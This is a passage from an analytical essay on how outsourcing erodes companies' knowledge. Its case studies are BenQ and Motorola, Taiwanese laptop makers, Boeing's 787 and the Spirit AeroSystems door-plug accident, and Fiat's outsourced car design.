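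Fine and Whitney would have placed Dell in a potential trap, because its product was made of standard parts and its suppliers knew at least as much about it as Dell did. Dell escaped the worst of it because many suppliers could do the work and few could reach its customers. But its position depended on the standards staying fixed. The netbook hurt the established brands partly because Asus departed from the usual laptop design.

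### Motorola and BenQ

Motorola's experience with the Taiwanese company BenQ is shorter and better documented. BenQ was one of several firms that designed mobile phones, mostly cheap ones, for sale under other companies' names. Hilmola and colleagues explain that this appealed to brands because they could fill a gap in their range without waiting for their own engineers, and the supplier carried most of the risk that the design would fail.

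In the early 2000s, Motorola had outsourced 20 percent of its handsets and planned to outsource more, according to RCR Wireless News. The publication also quoted an analyst who warned that contract manufacturers in other parts of the electronics industry had used what they learned from their customers to develop brands. A few years later, Motorola outsourced about a third of its phone manufacturing, and phones designed by other companies brought in about 22 percent of its revenue, according to RCR Wireless News' *Motorola reorders design, manufacturing strategies*.

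BenQ began selling phones under its own brand while still designing phones for Motorola, and Motorola cut ties with it in 2004. Neither company would comment, but people in the industry told RCR Wireless News that BenQ's brand was the reason. BenQ then reported a slump in phone shipments, revenue and profit for the first quarter of 2005. Compal, which sold no phones under its own name, reported a jump in shipments that many attributed to orders from Motorola. The break may not have been complete. Hilmola and colleagues write that BenQ was still making phones for Motorola after buying Siemens's phone business in 2005.

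Unlike Sony, which decided to bring some production back in-house, Motorola apparently replaced one outside designer with another, and most observers expected it to keep outsourcing about a quarter of its phone design. It could drop a supplier because it still designed most of its phones itself and built most of them in its own factories.

Other brands had the same worry. In a survey by the research firm iSuppli, 43 percent felt threatened by suppliers with competing brands, and 60 percent had put non-compete clauses in their contracts.

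BenQ's attempt to become a major phone brand failed quickly. It bought Siemens's phone business to get an established name, engineers and a sales network. In September 2006, about a year after the takeover, it stopped funding the German subsidiary, which filed for insolvency. The following year BenQ separated its contract manufacturing, now called Qisda, from its branded products.

### How a supplier learns, and what its clients can do

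The standard account of this danger is Arruñada and Vázquez's *When Your Contract Manufacturer Becomes Your Competitor* (2006), which appeared in Harvard Business Review in the same month that BenQ gave up on its German phones. It treats BenQ's purchase as an example of how a contract manufacturer can buy what it has not been able to learn from its clients.

A contract manufacturer learns mostly through its ordinary work. It sees its clients' designs and sometimes their trade secrets. If it works for several brands, it makes a wider range of products than most of them do and finds out which are the most profitable, without necessarily having to pay for the research behind them. The clients' orders also pay for its factories. Arruñada and Vázquez point out that without those orders, it might never have had the money or the knowledge to enter its clients' market.

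Large contract manufacturers start wanting to compete later, when they have all become efficient and their costs are nearly the same. Their products become hard to tell apart and less profitable. Research and marketing then look more attractive, and the clients may already have handed over some of that work. Arruñada and Vázquez cite Lenovo in computers, Haier in household appliances and TCL, which is now taking over Sony's televisions, as firms that became major brands this way.

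Arruñada and Vázquez considered outsourcing inevitable for most manufacturers and didn't advise companies to stop. Their first recommendation was to keep the newest and most important products in-house. Cisco kept enough manufacturing capacity for its prototypes and its most advanced routers. Porsche let the Finnish company Valmet assemble the Boxster, its entry-level model, but kept the 911, in which it introduced its innovations. From 2000 onwards, Alcatel sold most of its roughly 100 plants and kept about six for new and high-technology products. The recommendation was partly about secrecy, but Arruñada and Vázquez also worried, like Fine and Whitney, that a company that makes nothing itself will in time know too little to supervise its suppliers.

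Sony Ericsson, another of their examples, is less convincing. They write that it outsourced only older phones that competitors had already copied, but Hilmola and colleagues report that it outsourced most of its phone production and also used the design services of Arima, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer.

The rest of the advice is about managing the relationship. A client with a simple, generic product should sign short contracts and change suppliers freely. For a new and complex product, it should offer a long contract so that both sides can earn back what they invest. BMW's agreement with the Austrian firm Magna Steyr to assemble the X3 ran to more than 5,000 pages. Even with a long contract, the client should let the supplier work for others, because an exclusive supplier loses touch with new developments and never reaches the lowest costs. Clients should also check how a supplier has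 treated earlier customers. A supplier that offers to share another client's secrets to win an order will probably share theirs too.

Arruñada and Vázquez also wanted companies to strengthen their ties with retailers and buyers, since a supplier would find those ties harder to copy than a product. They warned against competing on price, because the manufacturer could nearly always charge less. Companies with unused patents could hire contract manufacturers to help them enter another company's market.

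The advice not to press suppliers too hard on price conflicts with what made Dell and HP successful. Arruñada and Vázquez thought that a client that demands too much in savings may provoke its supplier into selling directly to the client's customers. Wu, a researcher on the study described in *When a supplier becomes a competitor* (2015), suggested that paying a supplier enough might persuade it not to take that risk. In Taiwan, however, low prices seem to have kept most suppliers out of their clients' markets, because the suppliers had too little money to build a brand, even though they had every reason to look for better margins elsewhere.

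### Why most contract manufacturers never built a brand

By 2010 Taiwanese companies supplied more than 90 percent of the world's laptops, yet Yu and Shih considered Acer and Asus arguably the only Taiwanese PC companies to have become meaningful global brands. Contract manufacturers' net margins had fallen from over 15 percent in the mid-1990s to between −0.9 and 3.7 percent. Many of them wanted their own brands because of those margins, so a lack of ambition doesn't fully explain why so few succeeded.

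In 1999 Quanta, which became the world's largest laptop manufacturer, bought a Californian company, Q-lity, to sell laptops under that name. Managers elsewhere in Quanta often advised Q-lity to keep a low profile, because approaching Best Buy or Amazon might lead HP and Dell to withhold their orders. Q-lity soon retreated from the United States to mainland China, where it could sell only over the internet and through other distributors. Quanta closed the brand eighteen months later.

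Arima's experience showed how serious such a threat could be, although it lost its orders for a different reason. It made laptops only for Compaq, which rated it the best of its laptop suppliers in 2001 and 2002. After Compaq merged with HP, Arima lost the contract, and its revenue fell by 45 percent within a year. It eventually sold its laptop business to Flextronics, a contract manufacturer based in Singapore. Arima and Compal had both launched phones under their own brands in 2001, but Compal no longer had any own-brand phones on the market when it benefited from BenQ's quarrel with Motorola.

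Success stories such as Lenovo and Asus therefore make success look more likely than it is. Wu, too, expected most suppliers that try to enter their customers' business to fail. A few more have succeeded since 2010, when Yu and Shih's history ends. MSI and Gigabyte, two motherboard makers whose laptops were then minor products, later found a lasting market among gamers.

Acer and Asus started building their brands early, before a few large customers dominated the industry. Both began selling under their own names in Europe, where distributors were smaller and more open to an unfamiliar brand. They accepted years of lower profits than they could have made from contract work alone, which Yu and Shih credit more to the leaders' long-term vision than to any calculation of near-term returns. Contract orders gave them enough volume to keep their costs down. But neither company could keep the two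 businesses together permanently. Acer moved its contract manufacturing into Wistron in 2002, and Asus announced its own separation five years later.

Acer then began buying the kind of work it used to sell. Wistron still made most of its machines, but Acer could now order from other manufacturers too. Yu and Shih suggest that Acer could press them on price perhaps even harder than other brands could, because its people had experience making computers. At first Acer depended on its suppliers for capacity but not for knowledge, an advantage that Dell had largely given up in laptops. By 2008 Acer had reduced its stake in Wistron to less than 5 percent, and its younger managers would have to learn about manufacturing some other way.

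## Douglas and Boeing: from the DC-10 to the 787 and the repurchase of suppliers

Acer's younger managers had to learn about manufacturing without a factory of their own. John Hart-Smith, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Boeing, had worried about the same problem in 2001. He was an authority on the joints that hold aircraft structures together, but the paper he presented to Boeing's leading engineers that February was about business. *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001) argued that a company that outsources work also gives away the profit on it, and that if it outsources too much, it will eventually be unable to develop new products.

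### The DC-10 and Hart-Smith's warning

Hart-Smith based his argument on the history of Douglas Aircraft, where he started work in 1968. McDonnell had taken over Douglas a year earlier, and Boeing bought the combined company, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Before McDonnell's takeover, Douglas had built its DC-8 airliner almost entirely at its plant in Long Beach, California, with only the nose coming from Santa Monica. It then outsourced much of the DC-10, a larger jet that entered service in 1971. According to Hart-Smith, the suppliers made all the profits on the DC-10, while Douglas, as the prime manufacturer (the company that assembles and sells the aircraft), paid for all the cost overruns.

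He thought this followed from how such contracts work. A supplier's agreed price includes a profit, but the prime manufacturer can charge airlines only what the market will bear. If the supplier gets into trouble, the prime manufacturer has little choice but to help, because otherwise its production line stops and it owes penalties to every other supplier.

Outsourcing also made the aircraft harder to improve. When Douglas stretched the DC-10 into the MD-11, it added two short fuselage sections. Lengthening the existing sections would have avoided many joints, but Douglas would have had to renegotiate its contract with Convair, a supplier on the DC-10. Hart-Smith took part in a cost-reduction study in which about 90 percent of the proposals would have saved money if making the change had cost nothing. He believed few of those one-off costs would have mattered if the work had stayed in-house.

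Hart-Smith had watched much of this himself, but he published no financial accounts for the DC-10. The aircraft also had other problems. It competed with Lockheed's very similar TriStar for too few orders to support both, and Lockheed lost so much money that it left the airliner business. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, regulators grounded the type for several weeks. Douglas might have struggled to make a profit even if it had built the whole aircraft in Long Beach.

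The paper's discussion of specifications is its most important part for the question of lost knowledge. Hart-Smith pointed out that specifications for an outside supplier must be more complete and precise than those for a company's own factory, where people can correct an omission without involving lawyers. He then asked where engineers would learn to write such specifications if the company no longer produced anything itself. Fine and Whitney had left much the same question open. Hart-Smith proposed keeping enough production in-house for future engineers to learn from. He didn't say how much that would be, but he did remark that a company that creates less than 10 percent of what it sells cannot control its own destiny.

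He also predicted that the only supplier of a part would run almost no risk, because the prime manufacturer would probably buy the supplier if it could not solve its problems.

Boeing's managers wanted the company to become a "systems integrator", which designs the whole aircraft and assembles large pieces made by others. Hart-Smith thought there was too little money in this. Final assembly was one of the least profitable parts of the business, while suppliers often kept the lucrative trade in spare parts. Engines and electronics already made up about half the cost of a large aircraft. He suggested that a 5 percent profit on a quarter of the work (1.25 percent of the aircraft's total value) was worth more than a 15 percent profit on 2 percent of it (0.3 percent).

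Hart-Smith approved of some outsourcing. He thought a prime manufacturer should buy parts from a supplier with better machines and spare capacity, because precise parts save a lot of money in final assembly, but should never outsource for wages that were only temporarily lower. He admired how Airbus, Boeing's European rival, concentrated each kind of work in a few places, making all its horizontal tails in Spain and its wings in Britain. He also blamed accounting rules and a popular financial ratio, return on net assets, for making outsourcing look cheaper than it was.

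According to *Superstar engineer John Hart-Smith skewered Boeing's strategy* (Gates, 2025), Hart-Smith had just had heart surgery, so he presented the paper by telephone while a colleague changed the slides. After he hung up, Boeing's chief technical officer spent half an hour trying to rebut him. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* reported in 2003 that employees had emailed the paper across the company and pinned it to factory noticeboards. An analyst at Deutsche Bank called it "more of a rant than anything". By then Boeing was planning the airliner that became the 787.

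### Smaller steps, then a jump

Boeing had outsourced for decades before the 787. In 2003 suppliers did about 64 percent of the work, by value, on the airliners it was building. Engines made up about half of that share, so suppliers did a little under half of the rest of the work.

For *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy*, Destefani interviewed Chuck Agne, a director of supplier management in Boeing's defence business. Agne said Boeing first outsourced single parts, such as machined and stamped pieces of the airframe, because small shops could make them faster, better and more cheaply. A few years before the interview, the Long Beach plant that built the C-17 military transport also outsourced its tubing. Suppliers now had to manage their own production process, and some that were used to making single parts struggled. Boeing was also buying larger and larger subassemblies. The machine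 shop that McDonnell Douglas had run in Torrance, once the largest west of the Mississippi, no longer existed.

Boeing's oversight of its suppliers changed at the same time. It had once sent them many hundreds of inspectors to check everything before shipment. Agne said this was very costly and that Boeing now mostly checked whether a supplier followed approved procedures.

Agne knew that drawings leave things out. Sometimes a part won't come out right without a homemade aid that only one worker, who has made the part for 17 years, knows about. Boeing therefore gave new suppliers very little work at first. Some started with 10 or 15 parts and took several years to reach 2,000.

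The 787 was a much larger move toward outsourcing. Its fuselage and wings would be made largely of carbon composite, a light material of carbon fibres set in hardened resin, instead of the aluminium used in earlier airliners. Peterson (2011), in *A Wing and a Prayer*, counted about 50 partners in the programme. Mitsubishi built the wings, and Fuji built the box that joins them at the centre. Spirit AeroSystems of Kansas and Kawasaki of Japan each made part of the forward fuselage, Alenia of Italy made the centre fuselage and the horizontal tail, and Vought of Texas made the rear fuselage. Boeing kept the tail fin, some smaller pieces and final assembly.

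On the 787, Boeing changed what its suppliers did more than how much it bought from them. Boeing told Peterson that it purchased 65 percent of the airframe, about the same as on the 777, its previous new airliner. Airbus bought 52 percent of its airframes. But Boeing had never before outsourced the design of a wing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, Boeing had given suppliers detailed blueprints for earlier aircraft, but on the 787 it gave them looser specifications and had them draw the blueprints themselves. Some suppliers then passed the engineering on to subcontractors. Airbus claimed in an analysis that at least one major supplier had no engineering department when it won its contract, though Airbus had an obvious interest in making the 787 look bad.

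Boeing also planned to use fewer of its own people. In 2003 its vice president of engineering expected developing the 787 to take half as many engineers as the 777 had. Sorscher, who had worked for the engineers' union, agreed in *Market Discipline for the Boeing 787* that the 777 was also heavily outsourced. But he wrote that Boeing had invested heavily in bringing everyone involved in the 777 into joint design and manufacturing teams, which could react quickly to problems.

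Boeing made the change partly because it wanted partners to pay for some of the development in return for a share of later sales. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation consultant, told Peterson that the executives who had come from McDonnell Douglas "absolutely did not want to make a big investment", and that outsourcing was the only way to get the aircraft launched. Foreign airlines bought about 70 percent of Boeing's products, and some customers wanted work for their own countries in exchange.

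Boeing's managers thought they were keeping what was essential. One vice president told The Seattle Times in 2003 that the company would keep its core knowledge and its ability to integrate large systems. Boeing later called its sourcing decisions on the 787 "a natural evolution" of its earlier work. This large change could look like one more step because each earlier step had moved some work to suppliers without stopping Boeing from building good aircraft, and the total share it bought hardly rose. A manager who watched only that share would not have noticed that Boeing was now buying design as well.

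### What went wrong

Boeing had planned to fly the first 787 around late August 2007 and deliver it in May 2008. In July 2007 it showed the public an aircraft that was little more than a shell, with temporary fasteners in place of many permanent ones. Partners had sent fuselage sections to the assembly plant in Everett, near Seattle, without much of the wiring and equipment they were supposed to contain. Boeing's mechanics then had to finish work that Boeing had assigned to its partners, often without the right parts or instructions.

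Some pieces did not fit together, and the line had to wait for parts from suppliers that fell behind. Jason Redrup, a former Boeing mechanic who worked for the machinists' union, told Peterson that everything a mechanic needed for a job was supposed to arrive in a kit, down to the fasteners. Another mechanic once ran out of a particular washer and had to fill in paperwork to order a single one from the outside supplier. It arrived a day later. He had found it easier to get help on the 777 because the engineers worked in the same building.

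The 787 first flew in December 2009. Boeing delivered the first one in September 2011, more than three years late and after seven announced delays. Wall Street analysts estimated the added cost at $12 billion to $18 billion, on top of the $5 billion Boeing had meant to invest, according to a Seattle Times article excerpted by Daily Kos. Boeing had not said what it had spent.

Boeing also bought out partners, as Hart-Smith had predicted. In 2009 it paid $580 million for Vought's factory in South Carolina, which made the rear fuselage. The Los Angeles Times put the cost at about $1 billion in cash and credit. Boeing later bought Alenia's half of the nearby company that joined fuselage sections.

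Hart-Smith was less accurate about who would make the money. The 787's partners had put their own money into development, so the delays hurt them too, and Vought eventually sold its factory. He had written that suppliers take virtually no risk, but he was describing ordinary subcontractors with guaranteed margins. He also noted that when McDonnell Douglas looked for partners to share the risk of a later airliner, the MD-12, almost all the companies it approached asked to be subcontractors instead.

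By 2011 Boeing's executives had conceded much of this. Jim Albaugh, who ran the airliner business, told students at Seattle University that Boeing had given work to companies that had never used this kind of technology, and then "didn't provide the oversight that was necessary". He said Boeing had spent far more on the recovery than it would have by keeping the key technologies closer to home. He concluded that Boeing needed to know how to do every major system on an aircraft better than its suppliers did, and called Hart-Smith's paper "pretty prescient". The chief executive, Jim McNerney, said the plan had combined "too many firsts all at once", including new technology, new ways of designing and building, and more global sourcing. Boeing promised to do more of the design work itself on the next version, the 787-9, but did not give up outsourcing.

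### How much of the trouble came from outsourcing

Albaugh blamed how Boeing chose and supervised its suppliers, while McNerney listed outsourcing as one of several novelties.

The delays had several causes. Peterson's timeline attributes the January and April 2008 delays to supplier problems, and the December 2008 delay to supplier problems and a 58-day machinists' strike. The June 2009 delay came from a weakness in the side of the fuselage where the wing joins it, and the August 2010 delay from waiting for a Rolls-Royce engine. In November 2010 an electrical fire on a test flight stopped testing, and Boeing announced another delay in January 2011. If Boeing had made the wings and fuselage itself, it would still have bought the engine and could still have had the strike.

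The new composite material would have made the 787 difficult for anyone to build. Hart-Smith at first recommended metal. When Boeing chose composites, he advised against making the fuselage from one-piece barrels, each from a different major subcontractor, because joining them perfectly would cost too much. He proposed long curved panels instead, but Boeing went ahead with the barrels.

In 2020 Boeing found gaps at the joints that workers had not filled properly. Gates reports in *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane* that Boeing largely stopped deliveries for 22 months, and puts the cost of inspecting and reworking the aircraft at $6.3 billion. Another Boeing engineer told the US Senate in 2024 that the gaps could cause a catastrophic accident. Hart-Smith, by then retired, calculated that forcing a gap shut would not cause even barely detectable damage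 unless the gap was at least about 0.11 inches wide. The largest gap in a sample of 28 aircraft was 0.035 inches. He called the gaps a financial disaster but not a safety problem. The other engineer disagreed because he believed Boeing was not filling the gaps properly on most aircraft.

By 2020 Boeing had owned the former Vought factory for more than ten years, so the gaps are also evidence that bringing work back in-house does not by itself fix it. Regulators had asked Boeing why it had removed quality inspectors from several stages of assembly. McNerney had said in The Herald's *What Boeing did right — and wrong on the 787* that the delays had at least given suppliers time to smooth out the process, which looks too hopeful given the gaps.

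Badly designed contracts are another possible cause. In a comment on a blog post by the economist Peter Klein, Steve Postrel suggested that Boeing had spread the whole project's risk among its partners in a way that weakened each one's incentive to be on time. A partner has less reason to spend extra money on finishing early if the other partners bear most of the cost of its delay. He wrote that some smaller partners also ran out of money while waiting for payments tied to progress, so Boeing had to take them over. Postrel said he had this from other reading, and his comment is weak evidence of what the contracts contained. If he is right, Boeing could have avoided part of the damage by outsourcing the same work under better terms.

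Klein (2013), in *Does Boeing Have an Outsourcing Problem?*, went further and denied that in-house production is generally better for quality and coordination. He argued that companies struggle to get what they want from their own divisions as well as from suppliers, and that Boeing might have had the same problems if it had made everything itself. The delay to Airbus's A380 supports his argument. The aircraft was about two years late, largely because Airbus's own sites in Germany and France had used incompatible versions of a design program, so the wiring did not fit. Boeing later built a factory in Everett to make the 777X's composite wings itself, but that aircraft, due in 2020, has also run many years late.

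Klein's argument doesn't explain why Boeing had done better on the 777, even though it bought a similar share of that airframe from suppliers. Boeing seems to have worked more closely with its suppliers on the 777 and given them less of the design. Christopher Tang, a business professor who had studied the 787, said in Daily Kos' *Seattle Times reports that Boeing Engineers blame outsourcing lax oversight for 787* that a company in Boeing's position knows only what its direct suppliers are doing and cannot see how all the pieces fit together. This failure of programme management can't be separated from the outsourcing, because Boeing had chosen an arrangement that needed more supervision while planning to use fewer engineers. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework* (2014) similarly traces the delays to the interaction of who outsources, what they outsource, to whom and how.

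The parts of the 787 that specialists had long supplied give this reading some support. Rockwell Collins, which made the cockpit electronics, told Peterson that Boeing had involved it from the earliest stage and set up identical laboratories for the different companies' engineers. Its vice president was very pleased with how the systems performed in flight tests. He had a $3.5 billion contract to defend, but his company had plenty of experience in the work, and Boeing had evidently paid for coordination on these systems.

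The 787 is therefore an imperfect example of hollowing out. Boeing couldn't have forgotten how to build a composite fuselage of this size, because no one had yet built one for an airliner. It also had enough skill to take over Vought's factory and get the aircraft into service, so it didn't depend completely on its partners. But by outsourcing the work, Boeing risked losing the chance to learn from it. As Sorscher said of the partners' investments in 2003, "When they do it, we're not doing it." Boeing later paid to learn some of the same things after the program ran into trouble.

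Hart-Smith's warning about new products is harder to test. Since the 787, Boeing has brought out only updated versions of older airliners. Likely reasons include the cost of the 787, the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, and the pandemic that followed.

### Wichita and the door plug

Boeing gave up a more familiar kind of work when it sold its plant in Wichita, Kansas, which made the fuselage of the 737, Boeing's best-selling airliner. For older models, the plant had shipped the fuselage in three sections to the Seattle area, where, according to Hart-Smith, they never lined up properly. For the next generation, the plant finished the whole fuselage before shipping it, and engineers redesigned the joints accordingly. Hart-Smith praised this as a rare case of Boeing changing the design when it changed the division of work.

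In 2005 Boeing sold the plant, along with others in Oklahoma, to a group led by the Canadian investment firm Onex for about $900 million in cash. The buyers named the new company Spirit AeroSystems. The people, tools and buildings stayed where they were, so the sale didn't destroy any knowledge at first. But Boeing now depended on one outside company for every 737 fuselage, and no one else could make them.

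Spirit's quality problems became public in 2023. Boeing held up deliveries of some 737s twice that year, first because of faulty fittings where the tail fin joins the fuselage, then because of badly drilled holes in the bulkhead that seals the rear of the cabin.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. Although Spirit had made the plug and the fuselage, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, did not attribute the accident to Spirit.

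NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that the four bolts securing the plug were in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On September 1, 2023, Boeing's workers there noticed five faulty rivets beside the plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had installed them, so Spirit had to replace them. Spirit kept 26 locally hired independent contractors in Renton for such repairs. On September 6 one of them recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but a Boeing inspector found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit said that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. Two days later Spirit declared the rivets acceptable, and Boeing again rejected them.

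To replace the rivets, someone had to open the plug by taking out its bolts, which only Boeing's employees could do. Boeing also required a removal record, which lists the steps for putting the parts back and requires an inspector to check them. On September 18 someone opened the plug without creating this record. By the following evening, after Spirit had replaced the rivets, someone had closed the plug without the bolts. Because there was no record of the opening, no inspector checked the plug, and workers covered the area with insulation. The plug then moved upwards by fractions of an inch on each flight until it came loose. No one who spoke to the investigators said they knew who had opened or closed it.

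Investigators found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the rules for removing parts. They listed poor supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, as a contributing cause. Spirit was responsible for the bad rivets and the false repair record, which made it necessary to open the plug, but not for the missing bolts.

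Boeing's own employees had done the work in Boeing's factory, so outsourcing alone doesn't explain the accident. But the split between the two companies made the repair more complicated than necessary, because one had to fix the rivets and the other had to provide access. The request went back and forth for more than two weeks while the aircraft moved down the production line.

The investigation also shows how a company can lose know-how without outsourcing anything. Boeing lost many experienced workers between 2018 and 2022, when it cut 737 production after the two crashes and again during the pandemic. It then hired people who had never worked in manufacturing. Workers on the door team learned mostly on the job, from more experienced colleagues, and no one kept a list of who had learned what. Records showed that workers had opened or removed a plug on only six aircraft between 2022 and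 September 2023, at a factory that built at least 30 a month. The one member of the door team who usually did this was on leave on the two days in question, and none of the team members on duty when the plug was opened had ever opened one.

Boeing's written instructions did not make up for the lack of practice. They ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions to the rule than cases where it applied, and Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years. In the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the agency's chairwoman said that Boeing and the FAA should have seen these deficiencies before the accident.

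### Buying Wichita back

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to buy Spirit for $4.7 billion in shares, or about $8.3 billion including Spirit's debt. It completed the purchase in December 2025. Airbus took over the Spirit plants that made parts for Airbus aircraft, and Spirit paid it $439 million to do so because much of that work lost money.

Boeing thus paid several times what it had received in 2005 to buy back a company it had created. The comparison makes Hart-Smith's argument look slightly stronger than it is, since Spirit had grown, bought other plants and found other customers in the meantime. Boeing had also helped weaken Spirit, which depended on the 737 for much of its revenue and lost money every year from 2020 after Boeing cut production. In 2024, Boeing and Airbus both had to advance Spirit cash to keep it going. Even so, the purchase came very close to what Hart-Smith had predicted.

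It is hard to tell how much the purchase has improved the fuselages, because Boeing made other changes first. In March 2024, before agreeing to buy Spirit, Boeing began inspecting fuselages in Wichita and stopped accepting any with known defects. It soon reported far fewer problems with the fuselages that reached Renton. The FAA, which had capped 737 production at 38 a month after the accident, allowed 42 a month in October 2025, two months before the purchase went through. This suggests that Boeing could get better fuselages from an outside supplier by returning to the kind of inspection that Agne had described as too costly. Boeing has owned the plant again for only ten months, which is too short a time to show whether ownership improves the fuselages much further.

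Boeing's repurchase of the Wichita plant only partly answers whether a company can regain an ability it has given up. Spirit had kept making 737 fuselages in the same buildings for twenty years, so Boeing could buy back the ability, along with the people who had it, instead of relearning it.

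## Fiat's outsourcing of car design

In the early 2000s, managers at the Italian carmaker Fiat concluded that they had outsourced too much of the design of their cars. Unlike Boeing, Fiat could not afford to buy back what it had given up, so the managers had to find a way for its engineers to relearn the work while suppliers continued to do much of it.

Two management researchers, Markus Becker and Francesco Zirpoli, followed the company before, during and after this change of mind. In *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing*, they describe 79 interviews, about 145 hours in all, which they carried out between 1997 and 2008 with managers and engineers at Fiat, its two research centres and 16 of its main suppliers. Many of the interviewees at Fiat and the suppliers dealt with each other daily or weekly, so the researchers could check one side's account of a project against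 the other's. They published a warning about Fiat in 2003, two years before its managers settled on a remedy, so their diagnosis does not rest entirely on hindsight.

### How design moved to the suppliers

Fiat bought directly from more than 3,000 suppliers in the late 1980s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, which calls the company "Alpha". Most were small firms that made components and did little of the design. In the early 1990s Fiat began giving suppliers more design and engineering work, and by the middle of the decade it was outsourcing the design of complete systems, such as dashboards, seats and safety equipment. It wanted to deal directly only with the suppliers of these systems, which would manage the smaller firms below them.

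By the end of the 1990s, suppliers engineered up to 85 percent of a new Fiat model's components by value. This made Fiat one of the industry's heaviest outsourcers of design, although the figure includes work by Magneti Marelli and Teksid, two suppliers that Fiat owned. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) lists the brakes, seals, air conditioning, dashboard, occupant safety system and suspension among the outsourced work. But Zirpoli and Becker later listed the suspension among the few things Fiat kept, with the engine, sheet metal and chassis.

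Fiat's managers planned this outsourcing rather than drifting into it one purchase at a time. Becker and Zirpoli report in *Organising new product development* that the company set the goal of 85 percent at the beginning of the 1990s. It wanted to tie up less money in research and development facilities and to use suppliers' knowledge of new technology, especially electronics. Fiat would still choose the car's overall architecture, do most of the assembly, develop the engines and make everything work together. Much management research at the time recommended this division of labour, and computer makers already practised it.

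In 1996 Fiat reorganised to carry out the plan. It divided the car into 105 systems and set up a component unit to develop parts that several models could share. One manager compared the process to a relay race, in which this unit ran first and the team developing a particular car then had "only to integrate" what it received. But the unit passed about 80 percent of the components to outside firms. It also had limited say in choosing those firms, because the purchasing department, whose job was to lower prices, still had more power. Becker and Zirpoli argued that Fiat was integrating the products of its suppliers' knowledge without acquiring the knowledge itself, and risked hollowing itself out, with the savings coming first and the damage later.

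### Crash safety belongs to no single component

The weakness in the plan is easiest to see in a property such as crash safety. A supplier can test whether an airbag inflates in time and whether a seat belt holds, but how well a car protects its driver also depends on the chassis, the seats, the length of the bonnet and the position of the engine. If the stylists shorten the bonnet, the front of the car has less room to crumple, so the belts and airbags have to stop the driver over a shorter distance. An engineer then has to decide whether to restore the bonnet, alter the structure beneath it, move the seat or order a different airbag. Each remedy has a drawback, whether in weight, money, space or looks. To choose well, the engineer needs to know roughly how much a belt or an airbag can still be improved, and what else the improvement would affect.

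Fiat expected its project engineers to make such decisions, but they no longer designed most of the parts they were trading off against one another. In 2006 Fiat's director of vehicle concept and integration told Becker and Zirpoli that "you cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about". An engineer at a supplier said more bluntly that people who had never designed a complex component could not "really control what we do".

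Fiat's strategy depended on integration being a separate skill that a company could keep after giving up component design. Becker and Zirpoli conclude that engineers learn to integrate largely by designing components and finding out how they affect one another. A company that stops designing components therefore loses the practice its engineers need to integrate them.

Fiat's research centres still employed engineers who understood the outsourced systems in depth. But the roughly 3,200 people working on new cars, who dealt with suppliers every day, had only a vague idea of how to design the components they had to combine. This supports Cohen and Levinthal's doubt that a few specialists are enough. Fiat also put suppliers' engineers in the same offices as its own, a practice that many companies associated with Toyota. This didn't solve the problem, because engineers who spend their days managing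 a project learn little from designers sitting nearby.

### Why modular design did not help

Fiat had hoped to avoid many of these trade-offs by treating the car as a modular product. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review distinguishes between fitting systems together physically and getting them to perform properly together. Standard connections can ensure that a dashboard fits its opening and plugs into the wiring, but not that the car is quiet or runs without vibrating at high speed, because noise and vibration travel through parts from many different firms.

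Cars were also becoming less modular just as Fiat adopted the plan. Engineers had once designed the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust one after another, and a supplier could perfect the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust gases, largely on its own. With electronic control, sensors measured the oxygen in the exhaust and software used the readings to adjust the fuel supply, so a change to one part could affect all the others. Electronic control was therefore removing the divisions between parts that Fiat had relied on when it outsourced their design.

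Electronics also complicates the claim that Fiat lost its knowledge. The technology came from outside the car industry, so Fiat's engineers had never had some of the knowledge they lacked, as with Boeing's composite fuselage. Becker and Zirpoli mention both skills that had eroded and skills Fiat needed to acquire for the first time, but they don't say how much of the trouble came from each.

### Late and expensive projects

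Fiat's engineers knew too little about the components to describe what they needed, so early in a project they gave suppliers vague and incomplete instructions. Later they found that the systems did not work together as they should. They also sometimes asked for better components than the car needed. A late redesign required Fiat to coordinate several companies and negotiate over the cost. It also delayed the launch and made it harder for the new model to break even.

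Fiat still fixed most of the performance problems before its cars went on sale. Becker and Zirpoli therefore write that outsourcing did not alter Fiat's ability to integrate systems as such, but elsewhere they describe a substantial hollowing out of that ability. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that Fiat could still produce the car it wanted but needed more time, money and redesign. They give no figure for the extra cost. A test drive of the finished car would not have revealed this decline in efficiency, and a manager could have blamed each delay on a supplier.

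By the early 2000s Fiat's market share was falling, and in 2004 the company came close to bankruptcy.

### Choosing what to design again

Fiat's managers started to consider reversing their strategy around 2000, but, as one later said, they had "no money and no time". They found a solution only in 2005, after Fiat appointed a new chief executive and a new chief technology officer.

They began by asking how much each component affected the qualities that customers valued most, such as comfort, handling and safety, and how strongly it interacted with the rest of the car. Fine and Whitney's grid likewise considered how cleanly an item separates from the product, but Fiat's version also took account of what buyers wanted.

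| | Small effect on what customers value | Large effect on what customers value |
|---|---|---|
| **Interacts little with the rest of the car** | The supplier develops it from broad specifications (air conditioning) | The supplier develops it from very detailed specifications (brakes) |
| **Interacts strongly with the rest of the car** | Fiat and the supplier design it together, but the supplier holds the detailed knowledge (safety system) | Fiat keeps the design skills in-house (suspension and handling) |

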